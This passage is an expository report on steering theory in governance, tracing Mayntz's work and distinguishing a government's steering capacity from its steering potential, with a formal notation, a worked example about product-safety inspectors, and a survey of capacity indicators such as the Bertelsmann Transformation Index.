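# Steering capacity and steering potential in the governance of emerging technologies

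## Political steering and how its theory developed

Steering is a deliberate attempt by a public authority to move a social, economic or technical process towards a goal. Governments try to influence new technologies by paying for research, writing safety rules, buying products, and taxing or banning particular uses. A government's steering capacity is the effect it can have on a technology now, with the money, legal powers and staff it already has. Its steering potential is the effect it could have if it were better equipped, for instance with more technical experts or a new law.

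An emerging technology is new and growing fast, and its uses and effects are still uncertain. A government that wants to steer one therefore has to choose its goals and tools before anyone knows what people will mostly use it for. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write text, program computers and do many other kinds of work. A model belongs to the frontier only until newer models overtake it, so the systems and companies the term covers keep changing.

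### The four elements of steering

The theory of steering developed mainly in West German political science. The sociologist Renate Mayntz helped to build it and later told its history in *Steering*, a handbook chapter. The German word *Steuerung* entered the social sciences in the 1960s as a translation of the English "control", a term central to cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves) and to the work of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Sociologists then broadened it to cover every form of social coordination, including markets and networks, while political scientists kept a narrower meaning of deliberate political attempts to direct society or some part of it, including the economy.

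Steering in this narrower sense has four elements. The steering subject is the actor that steers, typically a government or another public authority. It uses steering instruments to pursue a policy goal. Law is the most important instrument; others are money, information and the direct provision of services. The steering object is the group or process that the subject wants to change. For example, if a national regulator requires AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, the regulator is the subject, the legal rule is the instrument, fewer accidents are the goal and the companies are the object.

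With technology, the object of political steering is usually people and organisations rather than the technology itself. Mayntz (2009), in *Über Governance*, a collection of her essays, points out that the German state does not produce technical innovations and can act only on the non-state actors who make or use them. She names nationalised economies as the exception. The object also changes as a technology matures. Governments have to encourage researchers during invention, manufacturers when the invention is becoming a stable product, and buyers when the product reaches the market.

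Mayntz (2004), in *Governance Theory als fortentwickelte Steuerungstheorie?*, restates her 1987 definition of steering as goal-directed action, which the analyst must distinguish from its effect. If only successful attempts counted as steering, nobody could ask why steering fails, which was the question that drove the theory for most of its history. Mulgan (2020), in *Steering through capability*, counts the American laws against alcohol, and later those against drugs, as attempts at steering, but says neither had much success. A government may also get the outcome it wanted for reasons unrelated to the government, so a good result is not in itself evidence of steering.

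The 1987 definition also requires steering to have an identifiable actor, which excludes the influence of prices or customs on behaviour. Under the definition, this actor tries to turn an existing social system, which has a development of its own, in a particular direction. A government that steers a technology is therefore intervening in something that would develop without it.

### Planning, failed reforms and implementation

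In the 1960s West Germany was still building a democratic state that could serve the public good, and planning seemed to be the way to do it. An old German tradition of thought about the state also saw government as a force that disciplines selfish private interests. By the late 1960s, in Mayntz's words, a "veritable planning euphoria" had developed. The theory of this period was largely prescriptive and dealt with how governments should plan. It treated the government and its administration as society's control centre, which left poor planning as almost the only explanation when things went wrong.

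Many of the reforms then missed their goals, and around 1970 political scientists began to study policy as it happened. They first found that governments make mistakes because they lack information about a problem or because they have the facts but misunderstand cause and effect. German technology policy is an example of the second kind of mistake. According to Mayntz, early post-war support for technology rested on the idea that innovation runs in a straight and fairly controllable line from research to product, and in the 1960s the government mainly paid for selected projects in industrial research. From about the mid-1970s this approach looked out of date. Officials came to see that users influence development and that development in turn influences research, and they moved money towards basic research, small firms and the transfer of knowledge between science and industry. Programmes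 based on the old and new ideas ran side by side for decades.

Research on the same failed reforms also blamed the wrong choice of instrument and a lack of resources. A government can understand a problem well and still choose an unsuitable instrument, or it may know the right one but be unable to use it because the constitution forbids the intervention or the budget has no room for a subsidy. Mayntz's *Von der Steuerungstheorie zu Global Governance* argues that a government must first identify the problem and its causes correctly, then choose an effective instrument. That choice depends on its money and power and on where it can intervene in the problem. Legal and organisational arrangements affect both steps, so researchers in these years also looked closely at how ministries organise their work.

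A correct diagnosis and a suitable instrument achieve little if the administration carries out the decision badly. The early theory had taken execution for granted. The American political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky changed this with *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal programme in Oakland, California. Mayntz calls it path-breaking because it made clear that the best design can fail in the execution. A wave of similar research followed in the 1970s. This added further causes of failure to the theory. Agencies may lack the staff and skills that researchers now study as policy capacity, and the officials who apply a rule may not believe in it.

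Mayntz (2001), in *Zur Selektivität der steuerungstheoretischen Perspektive*, adds that implementation researchers themselves sometimes recognized that it can be much more sensible to leave a foolish law unenforced than to carry it out faithfully. Steering theory never built on this remark to examine systematically whether the original diagnosis was sound.

### The crisis of governability, and two kinds of limit

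Earlier explanations of failure focused mainly on the government and its agencies. In the second half of the 1970s, theorists began to pay more attention to the people and organisations that policies were meant to steer. Oil crises and slower growth had shaken confidence in the interventionist state, new social movements were protesting in unfamiliar ways, and some citizens refused to comply with the law. Political scientists spoke of a crisis of governability, and the German scholars Wilhelm Hennis, Peter Graf Kielmansegg and Ulrich Matz edited two volumes on the subject in 1977 and 1979. Theorists added resistance from target groups to their explanations of failure. These groups comply selectively, and powerful actors in a policy field can subvert a measure from within. In liberal democracies, the constitution also protects the autonomy of firms and associations, so the state may not simply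 override it.

This gave the theory a distinction between the subject that steers and the object being steered, on which any estimate of steering capacity depends. *Steuerungsfähigkeit* is the subject's ability to steer, which includes a government's knowledge, instruments and resources, and how well its agencies carry out decisions. *Steuerbarkeit*, or steerability, is how far the object's own structure and interests allow it to be moved. Mayntz argues that separating subject from object makes it possible to examine the two systematically. They can vary independently, so a rich and competent government may be unable to move an industry, while a weak one may get results from an industry whose firms already want the change.

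Steerability differs a great deal between policy fields. Young people and single-parent households are too numerous for a ministry to negotiate with each of them. In a field with a few large organisations, the government can negotiate with them both when it designs a policy and when it carries the policy out, though large organisations also have more means to resist. Technologies differ in the same way. In Mayntz's example, a few big institutions, many of them public, do most of the research and development in nuclear technology, whereas nanotechnology is spread over numerous institutes, some of them small and many of them private. A field's structure can also change over time, for example when firms and markets become international.

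In practice, a government's steering capacity and its target's steerability are harder to separate than the terms suggest. Scattered households, for example, are nearly impossible to steer by negotiation but fairly easy to steer with a petrol tax. Steerability thus depends partly on the government's instruments, so it is safer to describe it relative to a given set of instruments than as a fixed property of the target. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that politics can steer society at all, but empirical researchers mostly asked under which conditions particular attempts succeed.

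### From steering to cooperative governance

Disappointment with central control led governments to change their instruments first. They relied less on orders and prohibitions and more on information campaigns, taxes and tax rebates. In the United States, environmental policy began to use market instruments in place of regulation. Then the style of government changed too. From the late 1970s, political scientists in Western Europe saw ministries involving business associations, unions and professional bodies in making and carrying out policy, or leaving whole tasks to them. In Germany, for example, organisations of doctors and hospitals negotiate fees with the health insurance funds, and DIN, a private body, sets most of industry's technical standards.

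This step added the dispersal of power as a cause of steering failure. Where several organisations each control something that a solution needs, the state cannot produce the solution by command, however good its plan. *An ironic twist of fate*, an article on public administration research in the age of governance, traces much of this view to the administration research that began in the late 1960s and demystified hierarchical steering. Ironically, that research lost influence once the new view had prevailed.

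Cooperation can also fail. The participants usually have different interests, so they may reach no agreement, or one that shifts the costs to outsiders. Mayntz lists conditions for cooperation that analysts of governance seldom discuss, including private organisations that can act independently and speak for their members, political institutions that can enforce decisions and that people accept as legitimate, and a minimum of social cohesion. She thinks the rich democracies broadly meet these conditions and many other states do not. Grande reviews two decades of research in *Governance-Forschung in der Governance-Falle?* and concludes that cooperative forms of governance have become more important for providing collective goods, but that their effectiveness seems limited and modern societies may have walked into a "governance trap".

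Scholars disagree about whether the state lost steering capacity in all this. From the old top-down point of view it did, and the political scientist Peter Katzenstein called West Germany "semi-sovereign". Mayntz replied in 1998 that control had mostly changed its form. The state still ratifies privately written rules, decides when negotiators cannot agree, and can legislate if self-regulation falls short. The mere possibility of legislation pushes the parties towards compromise, an effect political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". She did see a real loss where national governments had handed powers to the European Union and opened their economies to its market. At the global level she found no identifiable steering subject.

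Mayntz is more pessimistic in her later handbook chapter. She concludes that steering, as the forceful guidance of a process to a defined end, "becomes an illusion" in a world as complex and interdependent as the present one. She supports this with broad observations about international conflict and failed cooperation, but she also says that steering continues to be part of political reality. The two statements are consistent only if the illusion is comprehensive control and smaller attempts remain possible. She does not answer the empirical question of how large an attempt can be before it fails.

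When firms help to write the rules that bind them, it is harder to separate the subject of steering (who steers) from its object (who or what is steered). Mayntz notes that this makes it difficult to ask, within theories of governance, how steerable something is. The older vocabulary of steering keeps that question open, provided one remembers that those being steered often help to make the rules.

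### Two criticisms of the theory

Mayntz, one of the theory's founders, has criticised it mainly for its "problem-solving bias". Steering theorists assume that governments act to solve public problems, and they treat power only as a means to that end. Some write the assumption into their definitions. Yet politicians also want to win and keep office, reward their supporters and serve particular groups. Mayntz recalls a vague suspicion from the early 1970s, when she and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf were studying the conditions of "active policy", that their work seemed to take for granted that the highest aim of their client, the federal government, was to shape society. Advisers to public administrations had good reason to think so, because officials see their own work as service to the public good.

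The bias affects any judgement of what a government can do. Suppose a government announces a strict rule for an industry and then barely enforces it. A steering theorist will look for a shortage of staff or resistance from the industry. But the government may have wanted only the publicity, and then the failure is weak evidence about its ability. Mayntz contrasts Italy's corruption scandals with a Dutch government that made unpopular reforms in the public interest, knowing it risked its re-election. She asks researchers to examine the motives of the people involved in each case, even though motives are hard to establish. She does not ask for a grand theory that covers every side of politics, and she does not want to cut the link between steering and the common good altogether, since a purely technical theory would serve dictators just as well.

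Her other criticism is that the theory neglects democratic input. Theorists start with a problem already on the government's agenda and study how effectively the government deals with it, but not how the problem got there, who chose it or whether voters had any say. They could overlook these questions because they wrote about established democracies and tacitly assumed that elections and parties were working properly. The European Union, where the democratic process is visibly weak, made this gap hard to ignore. Cooperative governance widened it, because the private organisations in a policy network usually have no democratic mandate, and bargaining among them does not replace one.

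Mulgan restores the missing part. In his account of democratic steering, citizens give the government a mandate, the government turns it into policies, and citizens then help carry out the policies and report back on how they work. Citizens' input also affects how effective policies are. A policy that depends on millions of people changing their habits, such as recycling or giving up smoking, needs their acceptance, and a government that nobody authorised to pursue the goal is likely to meet more of the resistance that researchers found in the 1970s.

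## The difference between steering capacity and steering potential

Mayntz left open how large an attempt at steering can be before it fails. The answer depends partly on whether the government has to act as it is or has time to equip itself first. Steering capacity and steering potential are both estimated for a stated outcome, such as fewer accidents. Capacity is the largest effect the government can have on that outcome as it stands. Potential is the largest effect it could have after making the changes it could complete by a given deadline and within a given budget.

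Performance is the effect a government actually has, and it often falls short of capacity. Suppose a hypothetical agency has four inspectors, who can each complete five safety reviews of a new kind of product a year, or 20 in total. This year the minister has them spend part of their time on letters from the public, so they complete only 12 reviews, which is the agency's performance. Its capacity is still 20, because the minister could have left the inspectors to their reviews without any new money or law. With four more inspectors the agency could complete 40 reviews, which is within its potential if it can pay for the recruits and train them in time.

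How to fix a disappointing policy depends on whether performance, capacity or potential is too low. If an agency performs far below its capacity, someone has to decide to use what it already has. If the capacity itself is too small, someone has to hire people, pass a law or reorganise the work, which may take years. If even the potential falls short of the goal, the government must allow more time, spend more or aim lower.

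### Where the ideas come from

The German word *Steuerungspotential* (steering potential) appeared in the West German debate of the 1970s about whether the state was heading for a crisis. Several political economists, and social theorists such as Claus Offe, assumed that the state had nearly used up its means of steering or had blocked them itself, and that an economic or political crisis was therefore only a matter of time. Grottian and Murswieck (1976), in *Zur Wirksamkeit politisch-administrativer Steuerungsressourcen*, thought the evidence for this was too weak. They examined three resources a government can steer with: public money, public support, and the administration's ability to analyse problems and design programmes.

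They were nearly as pessimistic about money as the crisis theorists were. They quote a 1973 study by the political scientist Frieder Naschold and colleagues, who judged the fiscal steering potential of the budget process "largely exhausted". Medium-term financial planning could set priorities across the government only if the ministries first planned their tasks together, which they had never managed to do. The state also had to spend more to keep private business expanding, but the money came out of the same production it was trying to support. Local authorities had even less fiscal room.

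Grottian and Murswieck found more slack in the other two resources. Governments left public support unused, sometimes because officials did not notice it and sometimes because they feared demands they could not meet. Inside the ministries, early drafts of bills were often more ambitious than outsiders assumed. Officials then tried to anticipate every likely source of resistance before the public had seen the draft, and much of the content disappeared in the bargaining that followed. Grottian and Murswieck therefore thought a government could activate a latent reserve in the state's staff and programmes. They expected less from reorganising ministries, since the few available studies showed no firm link between a ministry's structure and the content of its policies. They acknowledged that their own evidence was narrow, since it came mainly from a survey of attitudes among federal officials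 in Bonn and a handful of case studies.

Part of the reserve they describe was capacity that the government was not using, since the officials and the drafts already existed. But officials who have learned to avoid conflict may need years to work differently, and a change that takes years belongs to potential. Naschold's "potential" refers to what was left in an existing instrument, so it is closer to capacity as defined above.

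*Staatliche Steuerung in Perspektive*, Derlien's commentary on a conference about state steering, uses *Steuerungspotential* more broadly, for how far state intervention can influence social and economic processes that would otherwise run by themselves. Derlien also advises researchers to pay attention to time. One research team studied the implementation of Germany's 1974 federal air pollution law about two years after its adoption, while other case studies follow a programme for twenty years. Over the longer period, surrounding conditions change and instruments such as law or money can wear out with use, so he suggests that claims about an instrument's effectiveness may have to be limited to a period. For the same reason, estimates of steering capacity need a date and estimates of steering potential need a time horizon.

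Dutch writers also use several terms. In *Bestuurbaarheid*, Rosenthal (1982) observed that the government's *sturend vermogen* (steering ability) seemed to have shrunk while its organisation grew. He attributed this ability largely to political willpower and daring, though he also allowed for causes inside the administration. The definitions used here place political will under performance, since a government that lacks the will to use a power still has it. *Sturingsvermogen van de overheid bij transitieopgaven* (Ministerie van BZK, 2023), a literature review by the Dutch interior ministry, uses *sturingsmogelijkheden* (steering possibilities) on its cover and *sturingsvermogen* (steering ability) on its title page. The distinction defined at the start of this section is a working one drawn from several literatures, not an established doctrine.

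### A formal definition

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts (*p*) and the outcomes it intends (*y*). The definition is based on the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power, in which one party has power over another to the extent that it can make the other act differently from how it would have acted anyway. A subsidy for electric cars is therefore no evidence of capacity if the buyers would have bought the same cars without it.

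In Lindvall and Teorell's account, states change behaviour with coercion, incentives and persuasion. Suppose a state wants a citizen to pay her taxes and she would rather evade them. Writing *u* for how much she values something, coercion works if

*u*(paying) > *u*(evading) − *u*(punishment).

An incentive adds a reward for paying, so that *u*(paying) + *u*(reward) > *u*(evading). Persuasion changes how much a person values paying and evading. How well each works depends on the state's resources, *r*, most importantly revenue, skilled staff and information. For example, the state can only punish evaders if it can identify them.

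Resources alone do not amount to capacity. Lindvall and Teorell cite the political scientist David Baldwin's "paradox of unrealized power", the observation that a state's visible resources cannot by themselves explain how powerful it is. Resources are also only partly interchangeable. A state with an excellent tax office may have nobody who can judge whether a new medical device is safe, so its capacity varies by policy and outcome.

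Lindvall and Teorell's paper also contains the idea closest to steering potential. At any moment, a government can use its resources for the outcomes it wants now or invest in resources that will make its later policies more effective. They take this idea from the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, and define state-building as this kind of investment.

The following notation extends Lindvall and Teorell's framework and does not appear in their paper. Let *c* stand for the conditions under which a government acts, including its money and staff, its legal powers, the way its institutions work and the structure of the target. The present conditions are *c*₀. *P*(*c*) is the set of policies open to the government under conditions *c*. *E*(*p*, *c*) is the effect of a policy, meaning the outcome if the government carries out *p* minus the outcome if it does nothing. Then:

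Capacity = the maximum of *E*(*p*, *c*₀) over all policies *p* in *P*(*c*₀)

Potential(*H*, *K*) = the maximum of *E*(*p*, *c*) over all conditions *c* in *R*(*H*, *K*) and all policies *p* in *P*(*c*)

*R*(*H*, *K*) is the set of conditions that could hold at time *H* if the government spends no more than *K* on changing them. Performance is *E*(*p*, *c*₀) for the policy the government actually carries out, so it cannot exceed capacity.

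Lindvall and Teorell separate a state's capacity from the range of orders it is free to give. They illustrate the difference with an image that the sociologist Michael Mann took from *Alice in Wonderland*. The Red Queen can order Alice's head cut off, but she also needs the ability to hunt Alice down. In the notation above, *P*(*c*₀) contains the orders the Queen may give, and *E* is small if her soldiers cannot find Alice. Either can limit what she achieves. The definitions here instead count a regulator's legal powers towards its steering capacity, because a regulator with no power to recall a product cannot recall it, however good its inspectors are.

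Lindvall and Teorell also count only outcomes that a state's leaders want, and they note that this makes it hard to compare states whose leaders have very different aims. Here the analyst chooses the outcome in advance, such as the number of accidents a year, and can then ask what a government could do about accidents even if it takes no interest in them. Such a government has some capacity but no performance, a case that the "problem-solving bias" in steering theory made hard to see.

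Steering potential is never lower than the capacity the government would have at time *H* if it invested nothing, because it can always choose to invest nothing. But potential can be lower than the government's capacity today, because the target will also have developed by time *H*, and the government may be unable to restore present conditions however much it invests.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 products are on the market when the agency with four inspectors starts work. Each inspector can do five reviews, so together they can review 20 products, or 50% of the market. Nobody would do these reviews without the agency, so the whole 50% counts as its effect.

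If the government doubles the staff to eight and the market stays at 40 products, the agency can review them all, and coverage reaches 100%. If the market grows to 80 products, the eight staff can still review only 40, and coverage is 50%. Without new staff, coverage of the larger market falls to 25%.

| Inspectors | Reviews a year | Coverage of 40 products | Coverage of 80 products |
|---|---|---|---|
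| 4 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 16 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

If the market doubles and the budget pays for only four recruits, the agency's capacity today and its potential at the end of the period are both 50%. The recruits still double the agency's effect, because it would cover only 25% of the larger market without them, but a minister who compares only the two 50% figures might think they were a waste of money. Covering the whole of the larger market would take 16 inspectors, four times the present staff.

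Time and cost determine which row of the table the agency can reach. If recruits need 18 months of training and *H* is a year away, the agency cannot have eight trained inspectors by then, however much the government is willing to pay. Training also reduces present capacity. If two of the four inspectors spend a year teaching, the agency completes only ten reviews that year, covering 25% of the original 40 products. Lindvall and Teorell describe this choice between present results and later resources.

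The government can also change other conditions. Suppose two departments have to approve every review, and removing one approval raises each inspector's output from five reviews to eight. The four inspectors would then complete 32 reviews and cover 80% of the original market. Parliament could also pass a law that makes manufacturers pay approved laboratories to do some of the reviews. If manufacturers built their products in pairs around a shared design, so that one review was enough for both, 20 reviews would cover all 40 products. The agency's potential is the best result that any combination of such changes could achieve within the time and budget. Estimating it takes more work than a calculation based on staff alone.

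Coverage is only a proxy for safety. If a few products cause nearly all the accidents and the inspectors review those first, 50% coverage could bring most of the possible benefit. The agency could also review every product and prevent no accidents if its reviews were careless. A fuller calculation would count the accidents prevented, though these are harder to attribute to the agency than reviews are.

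### Williams's objection

The word "capacity" already refers to something hypothetical. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Williams (2020) collects definitions from economists, political scientists and development agencies, and finds that nearly all of them describe what a state or an organisation would be able to do. One definition is "potential to perform". Williams thinks the concept is useful for comparing countries over long periods, but objects to using it to explain why a particular agency succeeds or fails with a particular policy.

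According to Williams, a bureaucracy achieves its potential only if it acts like a single person carrying out clear instructions as well as possible. Economists sometimes model firms this way, assuming they get the most output from their inputs. But real bureaucracies consist of many people, who may not want to work together or may not know how. Much of their work passes through several steps, so one weak step can spoil the rest, and adding skilled staff elsewhere may change little. Cooperation depends on informal understandings that build up over years, so two organisations with the same rules, pay and procedures can perform very differently.

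A typical government agency also answers to ministers and parliament, and often to auditors and the finance ministry, while interest groups and newspapers press their own demands. These groups keep fighting over a policy after it is adopted. The agency may have to speed up for one of them and slow down for another, so there may be no single goal to compare its results against.

Williams's clearest example is healthcare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance. The federal government has high capacity by any general measure, and the website was a political priority, yet its launch failed badly. The government employed many people with the right technical skills and had the money to hire more, but it allocated them badly and set unrealistic deadlines for political reasons. Authority was so divided that decisions came late and contractors received inconsistent guidance. Conversely,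 states with low capacity can improve their results. Williams cites research by the political scientist Peace Medie on police reform after the wars in Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire, two states that most scholars would rate as low in capacity. Medie found that their formal institutions could still be made to deliver better results for marginalised groups.

Williams thinks that replacing "capacity" with another general term would not help, because the problem is the concept itself. His objection therefore also applies to steering capacity and steering potential, perhaps more strongly, since an analyst who uses both terms has to explain two hypothetical quantities instead of one.

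### Whether stating conditions, time and cost is enough

Williams also says that a good prediction of how an agency will carry out a future policy has to specify the policy and the circumstances around it. The definitions above require this, along with a deadline and a budget. Hardly any evidence could refute the statement that an agency has "low capacity", whereas next year's records may contradict the statement that it can review 40 products next year with eight trained inspectors and no change in the law. This specificity answers the part of the objection that concerns vagueness.

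The estimate does not show whether eight inspectors will work well together. The worked example assumed that output rises in step with staff, the kind of assumption Williams criticizes. Suppose one lawyer has to sign every review and can manage only 25 a year. Eight inspectors would then complete only 25 reviews a year, covering 62.5% of the original market instead of 100%. The estimate will be too high until someone notices this limit and the analyst includes it in the conditions *c*. Lindvall and Teorell make a similar point about whole states. They recommend multiplying a state's resources instead of adding them, because a state that knows nothing about its population cannot make good use of its revenue.

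Informal habits are harder to classify as capacity or potential. It is safer to count them among an agency's present conditions, because if capacity means what the agency could do with perfect cooperation, it is a fiction of the kind Williams describes. Bad habits then lower the agency's capacity, and the gain from changing them is part of its potential. On this reading, the US government had less capacity to build the insurance website than one would expect from its staff and budget.

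The definitions also assume that somebody picks the best available policy. When a minister, a parliament and a finance ministry disagree, there may be nobody who can. Derlien criticised researchers for writing that "the state" steers without saying which body they mean. Naming the body helps here, because an analyst can then estimate its capacity and treat the consent of the others as a condition. For the inspectors' agency, a new law is within reach only if parliament would pass it before time *H*. *K* then has to include the political cost of winning the votes, which nobody can reliably quantify.

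Steering can also change the conditions it depends on. Van Assche, Duineveld and colleagues (2021), in *Steering as Path Creation*, argue that governance creates organisations, rules and kinds of knowledge that affect what a government can steer later, and that people may react unexpectedly to its goals. If the agency announced that it would review every new product from next year, manufacturers might rush their products to market this year. The number of products, which the worked example treated as given, would then depend partly on the policy. Van Assche and colleagues also doubt that anyone can establish a direct causal link between steering and its effects except in rare cases, but they accept that straightforward implementation is possible under certain conditions, for example in smaller projects with short-term goals. Estimates of *E* are likely to be most reliable for such policies.

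Williams recommends that researchers pay more attention to what bureaucracies have done and less to what they might do. Lindvall and Teorell prefer to measure resources, because explaining results by capacity is circular if capacity was inferred from those same results. An analyst of the agency would want both kinds of evidence. If four inspectors have completed about 20 reviews in each of the last five years, an estimated capacity of 20 goes only slightly beyond the record. The figure of 40 reviews with eight inspectors is a guess about how a larger organisation would work. There is even less evidence about a power the agency has never used, such as recalling a product from every shop in the country.

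## Measuring what governments can steer now

The inspectors' agency did one kind of work, so an analyst could express its capacity as a number of reviews. A whole government does many kinds of work, which have no common unit of output. Researchers who want to compare governments, or to find the weak point in one, therefore use indicators. These are observable measures, such as staff numbers or expert ratings, that they expect to rise and fall with capacity.

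Researchers agree little on which indicators of capacity to use. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity* describes a fragmented field in which scholars write about state, administrative, governance and bureaucratic capacity and measure them in different ways. Addison (2009), in *Is Administrative Capacity a Useful Concept?*, found similar variety across political science, but also a core meaning that has hardly changed over several decades. Authors treat capacity as an ability within an organisation or system that is not directly observable but explains results better than observable factors do.

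### Three skills at three levels

The policy scholars Xun Wu, M Ramesh and Michael Howlett proposed a framework in 2015 that divides policy capacity into nine parts. Policy capacity means the skills, competencies and resources that government agencies have for designing and pursuing policy goals. Analytical skill is the ability to work out what to do, operational skill is the ability to get it done, and political skill is the ability to win and keep the support it needs. Wu, Ramesh and Howlett look for each of them in individual officials, in organisations such as agencies, and in the system of government as a whole. Mukherjee, Coban and Bali (2021), in *Policy capacities and effective policy design*, give examples for every cell:

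| | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Technical knowledge, skill with data, expertise in the issue | Creativity, agility, negotiation, coping with uncertainty | Knowing where interested groups stand, building support |
| Organisation | Skilled staff, access to large datasets and outside experts | Money, staff management, coordination, learning from experience | Reputation, legitimacy, backing from politicians and interested groups |
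| System | Government-wide data collection, competing sources of advice | Planning across departments and levels of government, clear mandates | Public trust, legitimacy, accountability |

The inspectors' agency depends on analytical capacity at three levels. At the individual level, it needs engineers who can interpret a test result. As an organisation, it needs records of past accidents that the engineers can search. Those records will be sparse unless hospitals across the country report injuries in a common format, which requires capacity at the system level. The system also needs competing sources of advice, because a government that listens to only one group of experts will probably share their blind spots.

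An official with operational skill can handle unexpected problems as well as routine work. When a test laboratory drops out at short notice, for example, the official finds another one and persuades it to offer an early date. The agency's operational capacity includes its budget and the way files pass from the inspectors to the lawyer who signs the reviews. At the system level, the law may leave it unclear whether the agency or the customs service should stop an unsafe product at the border. The product may then get through even if both organisations are well run.

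Political skill need not involve party politics. For example, an official might know that shops would support a recall if the manufacturers paid for the returned goods. The agency also needs a minister who stands by it when manufacturers complain. Public trust is a property of the whole system, and it affects how much work the agency has to do, since people who trust an official warning will stop using a dangerous product without a visit from an inspector. Mukherjee and colleagues note that governments that the public does not trust find it difficult to use orders and prohibitions.

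The table shows what to look for, but to get scores an analyst has to turn each cell into questions, for example by asking the agency's staff how often a review waits for another department and rating the answers from 0 to 10. Mukherjee and colleagues think all nine cells can be scored this way in principle, and they cite studies that have used the framework to assess governments' strengths and weaknesses. Another method doesn't require a new survey. *Policy capacity and governance*, a collection of essays that opens with the framework, includes chapters by Kris Hartley and Jingru Zhang on measuring policy capacity through existing governance indices and by Angel Hsu on measuring analytical capacity in environmental policy.

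Scoring produces a profile of nine numbers, and averaging them can mislead. If eight cells score 8 and one scores 1, the mean is 7.2, which looks high even if the 1 stands for a bottleneck, such as the lawyer who has to sign every review. Howlett and Ramesh address this by identifying "critical" capacities, which they compare to an Achilles' heel. Which capacity is critical depends on how a government steers. If it relies on markets, it especially needs technical knowledge, because its officials have to understand complicated financial and economic questions to regulate markets. If it relies on legal orders, it needs strong management to keep people from ignoring them. An analyst therefore has to know which instrument the government means to use before deciding which score matters most.

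Mukherjee and colleagues also criticise the framework for offering no causal theory. It does not explain how an indicator, such as the number of data analysts, is connected to the capacity it is supposed to represent, or how much a policy would improve if the score rose. For now, the framework is better at finding weak points than at predicting the effect of fixing them. They call for further research on which capacities have to come first, how capacities change over time, which ones particular tasks require and how they reinforce one another.

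### Capacity shared with others

Wu, Ramesh and Howlett count cooperation with outsiders as a government ability. *A Framework for Governance Capacity* (van Popering-Verkerk, Molenveld and colleagues, 2022) also counts the outsiders themselves. Like theories of cooperative governance, the framework is based on the view that public authorities depend on companies, associations and citizens. One of its examples is a group of farmers who want to improve the supply of fresh water by building canals with the water authorities, which neither side can do alone.

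Van Popering-Verkerk and colleagues developed their framework through a literature review and focus groups with people who work in governance. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one part of the subject, such as the ability to adapt or to collaborate, and they place the work of Wu, Ramesh and Howlett among these partial accounts. *Developing collective governance capacity* (2022), a summary of the paper by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), gives their starting definition of governance capacity as the potential of actors to coordinate their actions and use their resources in pursuit of collective issues. "Potential" here means what a network could do as it stands, so it corresponds to what this report has so far called capacity.

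The framework has five elements, which the canals can illustrate:

- **Collective action** is cooperation towards a joint goal. The farmers and the authority have to build the same canal, and each side's work has to fit the other's.
- **Coordination** means telling one another about goals, plans and threats. It can run between organisations at the same level, such as two farmers' associations, or between levels, such as the water authority and a national ministry.
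- **Resilience** is the ability to cope with a shock or use an opportunity. A dry summer could be either, since it damages the crops but makes it easier to win support for the canal.
- **Learning** includes improvement as well as reflection. People have to draw lessons together, and their organisations have to store the lessons so that they survive when someone leaves.
- **Resources** include money, land, staff, expertise, legitimacy and a good position in the network. The ability to exchange and mobilise them counts as much as having them.

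The five elements describe one network working on one issue, which avoids the problem of a national average, because a country can have a strong network for water and a weak one for housing. But they describe the network's capacity, and a government's share of it may be small. If the manufacturers in the inspection example own excellent laboratories, the network has more resources, but the agency gains steering capacity only if it can persuade or compel the manufacturers to test honestly. Manufacturers can also use the same expertise to fight a rule. To estimate what a government can bring about, an analyst would have to ask on what terms the owner of each outside resource would lend it.

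Networks also change as members join and leave and new ways of working together develop. ANZSOG therefore asks how to monitor governance capacity over longer periods, since a single assessment may soon be out of date.

### Structures, routines and the ability to change them

*Market-shaping states*, a paper on public sector theory, sorts a government's abilities into layers that help it deal with change. Structural capacities are its institutions, legal powers, resources and wider governance environment. Organisational routines are the daily administrative, managerial and professional processes by which it carries out policy. Dynamic capabilities are its abilities to notice new opportunities and risks, experiment with new forms of coordination, and rearrange its structures and strategies.

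For the inspectors' agency, the safety law and the budget are structural, and the path of a file from inspector to lawyer is a routine. If the agency notices an unfamiliar kind of product and moves two inspectors to a new team before the first accidents, it is using a dynamic capability. Structure and routines largely determine how many reviews the agency can do this year. Dynamic capabilities affect how quickly that number could change, so they matter for steering potential as much as for capacity. They are also harder to score in advance, because an agency rarely shows that it can reorganise until it has to.

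The paper argues that governments should do more than correct market failures and that public organisations help set the direction and pace of innovation. It also blames the public-management reforms of the 1980s and 1990s for pursuing short-term efficiency, which led governments to rely too much on consultants and lose in-house skills and institutional memory. If so, budgets can be a poor indicator of capacity, because an agency that replaces its engineers with consultants may spend as much as before but be less able to judge the consultants' advice.

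### The Bertelsmann Transformation Index

The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI) scores countries on what it calls steering capability. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, publishes it every two years, and the 2026 edition covers 137 countries. The index tracks whether countries are moving towards democracy and a market economy, so as a rule it leaves out those that had joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) by 1989, among them the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe. It also leaves out states with fewer than a million people, except Bhutan, Djibouti and Montenegro. A related set of ratings, the Sustainable Governance Indicators, covers OECD and European Union countries. *Concept and Methodology*, by Schraad-Tischler and Seelkopf, presents the indicators as a tool for highly developed states.

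For each country, one expert writes a report and rates the country on 49 questions from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). A second expert reviews the report and rates the country separately. Usually one expert is local and the other foreign. Coordinators then compare the scores within and across regions, and a board of scholars and practitioners makes the final decision. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments* (2024) describes the situation that deserves a 10, a 7, a 4 or a 1 on each question, and experts use the numbers in between for countries that fall between two descriptions.

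Three of the questions cover steering capability. For prioritisation, experts judge whether the government sets long-term priorities and keeps to them in a crisis. For implementation, they judge whether it achieved its declared goals. A government that carries out its policies effectively gets 10, and one that fails to carry out some of them gets 7. For policy learning, they judge how well the government replaces failed policies and learns from its own experience, other countries and outside experts.

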